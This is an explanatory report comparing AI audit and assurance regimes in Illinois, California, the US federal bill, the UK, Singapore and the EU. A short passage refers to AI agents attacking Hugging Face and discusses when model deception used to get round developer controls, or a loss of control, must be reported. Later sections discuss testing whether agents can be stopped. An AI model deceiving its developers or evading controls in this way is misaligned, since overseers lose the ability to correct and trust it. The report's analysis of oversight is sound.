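The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Customers and other auditors can read at least part of the report, which California's laws do not guarantee.

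The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The developer in the earlier example would lose $20 million in sales by testing for another month, so it would find it cheaper to break its promise and pay the fine. But a published report that it had skipped its own safety test might cost it more than the fine. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act.

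Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The definition is narrow enough that OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model used it to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behaviour met that test. California's expert group had been asked about a wider reporting duty for this sort of case.

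#### Who is qualified?

An auditor in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The act provides no licence, register or disciplinary board, as James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a larger and more formal profession.

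Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written standard but have less experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators know the models but mostly run tests and do not usually give formal opinions on legal compliance. The Malackowskis also say that many specialists have research relationships with developers, and that the act forbids such relationships. That claim seems too strong, since the act's ban on financial interests need not cover an unpaid research partnership. METR, which takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, might qualify if it wanted the work. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to Accenture, because doing business with a company is not the same as owning part of it.

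The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accountancy, which has spent decades agreeing on what an auditor must check. Nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether a developer's test for biological risks was good enough. The Malackowskis regard this as a normal early stage. They compare it with the early days of electrical safety, when an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory in 1894 that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

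California's register probably doesn't cover audits under the Illinois act, because auditors register by stating which California laws they audit against. If so, a developer could use an auditor that has never registered anywhere for its Illinois audit.

| | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | Yes, annually from 2028, if it is large enough |
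| What does the auditor check? | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's safety framework and internal controls |
| Who chooses and pays? | The client; an IVO's fee cannot depend on the result | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Who may do the work? | Registered auditors from 2029; IVOs must also show expertise | Anyone with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer |
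| Who gets the report? | The client | The developer and, in redacted form, the state and the public |
| What can a bad auditor lose? | Its registration or IVO status | No licence or registration under the act |

### The federal bill and the voluntary alternatives

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal plan yet for outside verification. Fathom says the bill would set one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and hold both developers and verifiers to it. The government would license competing verifiers, let them choose and improve their own methods, and revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

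This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea than California's laws are, because it links the verifier's licence to a standard for the models themselves. But "adequate" does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two verifiers could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether the developer had done enough. The developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. If the government waits for a failure in the field, it may wait a long time, as the calculation with five clients suggests.

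Fathom also wants the bill to give the government more power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without this change, the government might have to wait to force a repair even after a verifier had found a serious weakness.

The bill had not become law when Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported on it in October. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called for a committee vote in September. If the bill passes, it could replace part of the Illinois law, which lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's if the state finds them at least as strict. Unlike the California and New York laws on frontier models, the Illinois law requires those federal rules to include independent audits.

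Federal arrangements currently depend mostly on companies' consent. A company that skipped its outside audit would break a public promise to the president under the voluntary White House Accord, and in Illinois it would also break the law.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, has technical staff who can test models for the government. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. Unlike a commercial IVO, a public tester does not depend on developers' fees, but it still needs their cooperation. The agreements gave the center no power to block a release.

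### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible, because a stricter IVO would lose clients, as a stricter credit rating agency would have before 2008. Customers may not push IVOs to be stricter. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire code because a fire would destroy their own property, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer one with light checks and more features, since other people would bear much of the harm.

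Scholl also criticises Fathom's proposal for lacking the smaller penalties that Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to have. An IVO that can penalise a client only by withdrawing its certificate also harms itself, because it loses the client. It would be more willing to impose a fine or order an extra month of tests if the client could not then leave.

Fathom replies that fixed rules go out of date quickly, and that a verifier that could lose its licence has good reason to be careful. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Mansbach argued at the February panel that testing AI is hard because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. She expects competition to produce better tests, since an IVO with a better method would have something to sell.

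That depends on whether buyers can recognise a better method. A bank might pay for a test that catches wrong payments more often, because it would soon notice the difference. The bank would find it much harder to tell which IVO had the better test for biological weapons, and would gain little from knowing. Competition could therefore improve tests of everyday reliability but do much less for tests of catastrophic risk.

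The state laws' safeguards address only part of Scholl's objection. Both states ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will win it next year's contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who worked on both of the state's laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she had heard this from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ..." Gujarat at least made factories change auditors after three years, but California's laws contain no such limit.

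The threat of suspension for an IVO in California is also weaker than Fathom's argument requires. When deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow standards and doubts about the IVO's competence or integrity. The list omits harm from a model the IVO approved. Such harm might raise doubts about competence, but the IVO could answer that it had followed accepted methods.

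Neither state plans to repeat a sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. California's agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint. The client has the report but little reason to complain that it was too generous, so such a complaint would most likely have to come from the auditor's own employees. AB 1405 protects them from retaliation and stops auditors from using contracts to silence them, which may be its most useful safeguard.

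Illinois relies more on public disclosure. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Illinois's published audits would allow some of this. If one auditor found no deviations at five developers while others regularly found several, readers could at least ask why. Heavy redactions would make such comparisons less useful.

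Supporters of compulsory audits also disagree with some evaluation experts about what the law can achieve. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations often do the minimum when they need an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The Illinois act lets developers set their own thresholds, which leaves plenty of room for minimal effort.

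Scholl rejects random assignment, the remedy from Gujarat, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But the Gujarat experiment kept some competition by paying the more accurate auditors more. A state could likewise assign verifiers at random and send more work to those whose findings were confirmed when someone else repeated the test. Like the back-checks, this would work better for checking a payment limit than for checking a judgment about catastrophic risk.

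California could go partway in this direction without a new law. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further standards on auditors' independence and competence, so it could require a waiting period before auditors join a client or limit how long they keep one. The agency would probably need new legislation to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. California does not yet require developers to use an auditor at all.

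## Growing a market of testers: the United Kingdom and Singapore

The British government wants to build an industry of outside testers good enough that companies will choose to pay for their reports. It does not require AI developers to hire an auditor. Singapore has tried something similar on a smaller scale by matching organisations that already use AI with specialist testing firms. Each country also has a state institute that tests advanced models separately from this market.

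### How big is the market?

The British plan comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the market. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that 524 firms supply AI assurance in Britain and employ about 12,600 people. They contribute £1.01 billion a year in gross value added, which is their sales revenue minus what they spend on goods and services from others.

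Not all of these 524 firms are independent testers. The largest group is 225 AI developers, followed by 182 diversified businesses, 84 specialists, and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists contribute about £360 million. A developer that tests its own models can count towards the market, although a bank could not treat the result as a third-party check. The UK government repeats the figure of 524 in its 2025 roadmap but also mentions an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the industry depends a good deal on which firms are counted.

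The forecasts for 2035 are further apart. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion, assuming that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years even if many of its problems persist. That is roughly 18 percent a year from 2024. The roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year and assumes that barriers to the wider use of AI come down. The roadmap does not explain the calculation.

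For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the whole British AI sector's revenue at about £23.9 billion in 2024, and its value added is smaller than that. Under the higher forecast, the business of checking AI would therefore grow to roughly the present size of the AI sector. The £6.53 billion figure seems safer because it at least has a stated basis, but five years is a short record for such a new market.

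### Four obstacles and four steps

According to the roadmap, the main problem is quality. Customers cannot reliably tell good testers from bad ones, because technical standards are still incomplete and no existing AI assurance certificate comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The tools on sale may also be poor. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reviewed AI governance tools and found that about 38 percent mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could lead to harm.

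Skilled testers are also scarce. A tester may need to understand machine learning, law and the customer's industry, and few people know all three. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and not very practical.

Testers also struggle to get information from their clients. They may need to see the training data, the model's parameters, the limits on its use, and the records of how the client monitors and updates it. Clients may keep this information secret for the reasons described earlier, and some have never kept the records in a usable form. One technical remedy for secrecy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an outsider can examine a system without exposing its secrets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic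 and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted one.

The remaining obstacle is the pace of change. New models need new tests, but outside firms see little of how developers build the models, and investors have little reason to pay for research into testing methods.

The government responded with four steps:

- a consortium of expert bodies to prepare the way for an AI assurance profession;
- a framework of the skills that testers need;
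- a study of what information testers need from clients, as a basis for guidelines;
- an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new testing methods.

All of these help the sellers of assurance, but none requires companies to buy tests or developers to open their records.

### Certify the tester, the method or the firm?

The roadmap compares three ways of raising quality. It does not cover certifying AI products themselves, so none of the three would give the bank in the earlier example a certificate for its payment agent.

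| Route | What someone would check | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Whether an individual tester has the right skills and follows professional rules | Clients can recognise qualified staff, and newcomers can see a career path | Training is scarce, and the boundaries of the profession are unclear |
| Certify assurance processes | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | Clients know what they are buying, and different testers work in a similar way | Slow and expensive, while the best methods are still changing |
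| Accredit firms | Whether a company tests competently, impartially and consistently | A recognised mark that also helps firms sell abroad | Services vary widely, and few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to start with people, mainly because the other routes need standards that do not exist yet. A certificate for a testing process could suggest that experts agree on the right method when they don't. It would also discourage firms from improving their methods, because any change might require a new certificate. Experience in cybersecurity suggested that certification could be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many companies stayed out because of the cost.

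It is hard to write a single set of accreditation requirements for firms because one might review a client's policies while another attacks its model. UKAS can accredit firms for narrower jobs, such as certifying management systems, so the government expects accrediting firms to become more useful as standards develop.

Skills are easier to describe in general terms, and cybersecurity again offered a precedent. The UK Cyber Security Council has a common standard of competence that employers can use to judge applicants. Even so, according to the roadmap, it is too early for a regulated profession like law or medicine. The roadmap suggests starting with AI auditors, whose work is better established than other work in the market.

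This order makes sense if the main problem is incompetence, which it was not in Gujarat. A certified AI auditor could still want to please the client. Professional rules can help if breaking them ends a career, as it may for a doctor, but an auditor who loses a voluntary certificate loses much less.

### The consortium

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members, including UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The trade association techUK runs an advisory group for companies that build, buy or use AI.

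BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks. The consortium has to produce the skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a way to register, and a statement of what information testers need. It will also recommend how to align British qualifications with foreign ones and how the profession should develop. The code will cover independence, so it could restrict auditors who want a job with a client, which California's final law mostly fails to do.

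BCS says testers are likely to show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. A tester who breaks the code might be struck off, but could still sell audits as long as registration is voluntary. The register will therefore deter testers from breaking the code only if clients insist on hiring registered testers.

Some members also have an interest in the outcome. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and BSI offers its own service for testing algorithms and datasets. Both were obvious choices because they know how to run such schemes, but they may gain from a profession that relies on their qualifications and tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the two independent experts have less commercial interest in the profession's growth.

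Progress has been slow compared with the pace of change the roadmap warns about. techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced an event for 28 September 2026 to review the roadmap's first year. By then the consortium was less than four months old and still had most of its work to do.

### The fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The innovation fund was due to open its first round in spring 2026. That January, the government gave NPL £10.5 million for a new Centre for AI Measurement, which *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes as a central pillar of the fund. If that money came out of the original £11 million, only about £500,000 would be left for everyone else.

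Ministers have also described the fund's purpose in two ways. The roadmap says the fund should address the risks of highly capable AI systems. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to Parliament on the same day, says it will focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The two aims can overlap, but a better test for a factory's scheduling software would serve only the second.

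The centre at NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, will bring together companies and researchers to develop rigorous standards for AI models and help new testing tools reach the market faster, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means*. This may be the most valuable part of the plan, because it could make back-checks like those in Gujarat possible for more claims about AI. Suppose the centre developed a standard way to measure how long an agent takes to stop and how many of its actions still go through afterwards. A second tester could then repeat the measurement, and a bank could put a limit in its contract.

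Police forces had NPL measure the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition before they extended its use, and NPL subcontracted a private company (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*). Facial recognition suits this kind of measurement because a tester can know in advance who is in the crowd and count the mistakes.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot compel

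AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of DSIT. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI by doing research and by developing and testing safeguards. According to the roadmap, AISI concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, and does not cover assurance along the whole supply chain. AISI might test the model underneath the bank's payment agent, but the bank would have to find a commercial tester for the agent itself.

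The institute tests unreleased models when developers agree to provide them. It is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault. Its influence comes from its expertise, its direct access to ministers, and the embarrassment a developer might suffer by ignoring its findings or refusing its tests. Like its American counterpart, it needs developers' cooperation but not their fees. Its decision to let Mythos 5 use the internet during a test showed that it also has to control the risks of its own work.

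In 2024 the UK government said it would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, building on promises they had made at summits in Bletchley and Seoul. It also said it would strengthen the institute's role. Two years later it had not passed such a law. BCS describes the British approach as largely sector-based, where a financial regulator, for example, is responsible for how banks use AI.

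AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute have worked together to find out whether testers in different countries can examine models in a common way. With their American counterpart, they led a joint trial on one model in November 2024. The Singapore institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents the trial as a proof of concept for international testing. If such work succeeds, one institute could repeat another's tests, which would let governments check each other's results.

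### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's government approached the commercial testing market by running tests and seeing what went wrong. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its parent in February 2025 and released the results on 29 May. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists 17 organisations, each with a generative AI application, and the 16 specialist firms that tested them. Some firms tested more than one application, and two applications had two testers each. Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation found partners for others.

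The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application. It had to run technical tests on the whole application, so reviewing paperwork or testing only the underlying model was not enough. The application had to be in use or about to go into use. These rules address the problem illustrated earlier by the split $45,000 invoice, that a product built on a safe model can still be unsafe.

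The accounting firm PwC tested an internal question-and-answer chatbot at the Singaporean bank UOB. Other testers examined an airport's virtual concierge, an assistant for detecting money laundering, and a tool that interviews and screens job candidates. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already running, though seven of those were trial versions or open only to a limited group.

#### Testing a summary of a medical report

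One pair was Changi General Hospital, which had a tool for summarising medical reports, and the software company SoftServe. In a hypothetical test of such a tool, doctors pick 200 old reports, the tool summarises them, and two doctors compare each summary with the original. The difficulty is that the two doctors must first decide which omissions matter. Omitting a recommended follow-up scan could harm a patient, unlike omitting the make of the scanner.

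Suppose the doctors find no serious omission in the 200 summaries. A tool that made such a mistake in 1.5 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing this test. If the hospital summarised 400 reports a day, six patients a day would have something important left out of their summaries. The hospital could test more reports, but each one takes doctors' time. It could use another model to compare the summaries with the originals, but someone would have to check that model's results against the doctors'.

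#### What the organisers learned

In one of the pilot's main findings, IMDA and the foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board. The foundation's Shameek Kundu said the technology was not yet good enough to trust blindly.

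The pilot was also based on the idea that the right test depends on the setting. An invented fact is more dangerous in a clinic than on an office helpdesk, so the two need different standards even if they use the same model. A tester therefore cannot write one test and sell it cheaply to thousands of customers. Each customer has to lend its own experts to the work, and a small company may have none to spare.

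The results are less informative about how reliable generative AI is in general, because the organisations volunteered and those with a badly flawed product had good reason to stay away. Three of the 17 did not let the foundation publish their names. The pilot's rules also set no penalty for a poor result, so an organisation could learn that its chatbot was unreliable and keep using it.

IMDA used the lessons to draft a starter kit of voluntary guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* says the kit covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and attacks that trick an application into misbehaving. The foundation also planned to keep bringing deployers and testers together, and had signed up the first members of another group. A sandbox followed, which here means a supported programme of trials rather than a sealed computing environment. The foundation now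 publishes case studies from both the sandbox and the pilot.

### Who buys assurance, and why?

The British market for AI testing has grown even though companies have no general duty to buy it. A government study in 2023 identified 17 specialist firms. A year later the count was 84, although better searching may explain part of the increase. The firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies are already used to outside checks. Most customers want to protect their reputation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

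Some of this voluntary demand comes from other countries' laws. A study by British regulators found that more customers were considering the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they bought assurance. A British company that exports software may need evidence for a foreign authority even if nobody at home asks for it.

Customers' contracts can also create demand for assurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that investors now require evidence of assurance before investing, and that procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures, and techUK's members include assurance firms, which would benefit from this demand. But it is plausible that contracts have this effect, since a large buyer can make a supplier pay for a test it would not otherwise have bought.

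Public bodies in defence, security and policing have good reason to want their AI tested, because their mistakes can kill people or send innocent people to prison. Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. Many organisations wanted outside testers because they lacked staff of their own or distrusted sellers' claims, but others kept the work in-house. One intelligence agency had built its own system of checks before a market existed and now uses outside tools only for specialist tasks. Secrecy limits who can do the work, and vetting a new company takes time, so police forces often go back to the same few suppliers.

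Several people told the researchers that customers find it hard to judge what testers offer. Some customers see assurance as a box-ticking exercise, or assume that any product they buy has already been through it. Testers complained of short contracts and doubted whether pilot projects would lead to larger ones. They also concentrated on frontier AI, while their customers needed checks on many more ordinary systems. Interviewees said the Ministry of Defence's written policy on dependable AI had helped by giving discussions a starting point.

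### Reliability sells better than control

Frontier Economics attributes part of the weak demand for tests to positive externalities, meaning that a test also benefits people who did not pay for it. These externalities are likely to reduce demand for some tests more than others.

Suppose a bank can buy two tests of its payment agent for £50,000 a year each. The first looks for everyday errors and would save the bank £200,000 a year in complaints and corrections, so the bank buys it. The second checks whether staff can stop the agent and cancel payments already in the queue. That ability would matter about once in 50 years, when it would prevent £3 million of losses, or £60,000 a year on average. But the bank would bear only a third of the losses, and its customers would bear the rest. The second test is therefore worth only £20,000 a year to the bank, so the bank doesn't buy it, even though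 it is worth more than it costs to the bank and its customers combined.

The evidence on actual purchases is thin, but it supports the same conclusion. DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders found that 94 percent were familiar with performance testing and 94 percent with compliance audits, but only 35 percent had heard of red teaming. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and it is one of the few common methods that could reveal whether an agent escapes its limits under pressure. Many of the other services are advice, training and help with procedures. These can improve control if a client uses them to decide who may stop an agent, but they can also result only in a policy document that nobody tests.

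The Singapore pilot focused explicitly on reliability. In *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation calls for shifting attention from the safety of models to the reliability of the products that contain them. A person was in the loop in more than two thirds of the cases, and relatively few applications used models as agents, so most of the tests revealed little about how to stop a system that acts alone. Of the starter kit's four risks, attacks are the most relevant to controllability, because an attacker who tricks an agent may be able to direct it. The kit does not list failures to stop, or to hand control back to a person, as separate risks.

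That emphasis made sense for chatbots and summarising tools in 2025 but suits agents less well. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, has since warned that agents bring new dangers of malfunction and weaker human oversight, as Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* reports.

### Should the government make companies buy?

In a paper published by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the government to draw up a three-year plan for compulsory assurance standards and coordinate it with the EU and the United States. They also proposed £50 million in prizes and other payments for assurance technology developers that met specific goals. A firm deciding whether to spend two years developing a better test of shutdown controls would then know that it might win a prize and that customers would have to buy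 a test of that kind.

The roadmap's findings are the best argument against quickly requiring audits by law. If a large share of the tools use bad metrics and nobody has agreed on what a competent auditor must know, a legal duty would send companies to whichever firm could issue a report soonest. The researchers' three-year plan would leave some time for standards to improve, but only if somebody is working on the right ones. A government could also begin with the few tests that already have clear answers, such as whether a stop button cancels queued payments, and leave harder judgments about frontier models for later.

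Public purchasing is a milder form of pressure and needs no new duty on private companies. Hiroki Hibuka suggested something similar at the February panel on licensed verifiers, and DSIT has considered a version of it. In 2024 DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire for companies to assess how they manage AI, and hoped eventually to build it into government procurement. This would reach suppliers that have never thought about assurance. But suppliers would fill in the questionnaire themselves, so an official buying a payment agent would still need an outside tester to find out whether the agent stops.

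## The European Union: legal duties along the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives each firm legal duties for safety according to whether it builds, imports, resells or uses an AI system. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, most of which already apply. The duties for AI systems in sensitive uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

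The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The term therefore covers both the company that trains a model and the integrator that builds a product on it.

### Duties for high-risk systems

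The Act's heaviest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education, biometrics or law enforcement, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or are such products themselves. Paying a company's invoices is not on the list, so these duties would not apply to the payment agent in the earlier example, even though it could lose a great deal of money.

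A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It must then write down its reasons, which an authority can ask to see, and register the system. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026.

The table shows the main duties. The CE mark is the sign by which a provider declares that a product meets EU requirements.

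| Party | Before sale or use | When something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manages quality, documents the system, shows that it meets the requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system; investigates risks and informs the authorities |
| Importer, which brings in a foreign firm's system | Checks that the provider has done the assessment and paperwork and has a representative in the EU | Keeps the system off the market until it complies |
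| Distributor, which resells the system | Checks for the CE mark, declaration and instructions | Stops selling, and makes sure that somebody corrects or recalls what it has already sold |
| Deployer | Follows the instructions and puts competent people in charge of oversight | Suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |

Importers and distributors mostly check paperwork. They must act if they have reason to believe that a system breaks the rules, but a distributor can meet its legal duties without running the software. If a provider's declaration is wrong but the documents look normal, neither the importer nor the distributor is likely to notice.

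Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. An employee who needs a manager's permission to stop the system lacks that authority.

### When another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an importer, distributor, deployer or other firm takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

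- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. Using a general chatbot to rank job applicants could be an example.

The original provider must then help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help specifically includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to put such a statement in their terms of use. A customer that ignored it would have all the duties and no right to the original provider's help.

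Article 25 also covers suppliers that never deal with the final user. A firm that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, added breaches of these duties to the offences that can lead to a fine. A small customer can now point to a possible penalty when a large supplier refuses to answer its questions. The supplier can still invoke trade secrets, which Article 25 also protects, so the two may have to argue over what information is necessary.

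### The steps of a conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on subjects such as data, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. For the uses listed in Annex III, it fits into the following sequence:

1. The provider decides whether the system is high-risk.
2. It sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, and prepares the technical documentation.
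3. Either the provider or a notified body, a tester that a member state has designated, checks these against the requirements.
4. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and attaches the CE mark.
5. It registers the system in an EU database, with some exceptions.
6. It monitors the system in use and arranges a new assessment after any substantial modification.

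The use determines who carries out the third step.

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

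In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including migration and the administration of justice, no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. When a biometric system for the police or immigration authorities needs an outside check, a public supervisory authority does it instead of a notified body.

### How notified bodies qualify and stay independent

A testing organisation applies to the notifying authority in its own country, listing the types of AI system it can assess. It normally supplies an accreditation certificate but may offer other evidence of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the organisation has no certificate. The Omnibus added a list of codes for different technologies, including one that covers AI agents, so designation for image recognition does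 not entitle an organisation to assess an agent.

The rules on independence are stricter than California's. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not design or market high-risk systems or do consultancy work that could compromise its judgment. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability.

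A provider can choose any notified body, just as the implant maker PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. The Act's requirements for notified bodies don't limit how long a provider may use the same one. They make it harder to switch to another body after a failure, because a body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must tell the others. But a provider that expects a refusal could still switch before it is formally issued.

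Certificates last up to four years for Annex III uses and up to five for products. If a notified body fails in its duties, the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation and require the body to cancel certificates it should not have issued. The Commission can step in if the national authority does nothing.

The Omnibus created one exception to the provider's free choice of assessor. When the same company makes a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission is responsible for any compulsory outside assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The provider still pays the body directly but can't reward a lenient body with the next assignment. This arrangement resembles the Gujarat reform but lacks its random assignment and back-checks. The exception will cover few systems, because it excludes AI in regulated products, and most other high-risk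 systems need no outside assessment.

### Late standards and new dates

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a provider must make its system accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act does not set an acceptable error rate for ranking job applicants. The Commission therefore asks European standards organisations to write harmonised standards, which turn the legal requirements into technical ones. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. If the organisations do not produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write common specifications with the same effect.

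The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the system. The European Union gives these as its reasons for the postponement. It also admits that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The main dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
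| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The December 2026 ban allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

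The dates for high-risk systems are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, as Legal 500 points out, so firms might have to meet the duties in December 2027 before the standards are finished. Without standards, every provider of biometric systems would also have to use a notified body, unless the Commission had supplied common specifications.

Older systems get a generous exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor might therefore rush out a product in November 2027 and then put off a useful redesign. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

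### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The developer of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on the model what it can do and what its limits are. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists this among the basic duties, along with technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

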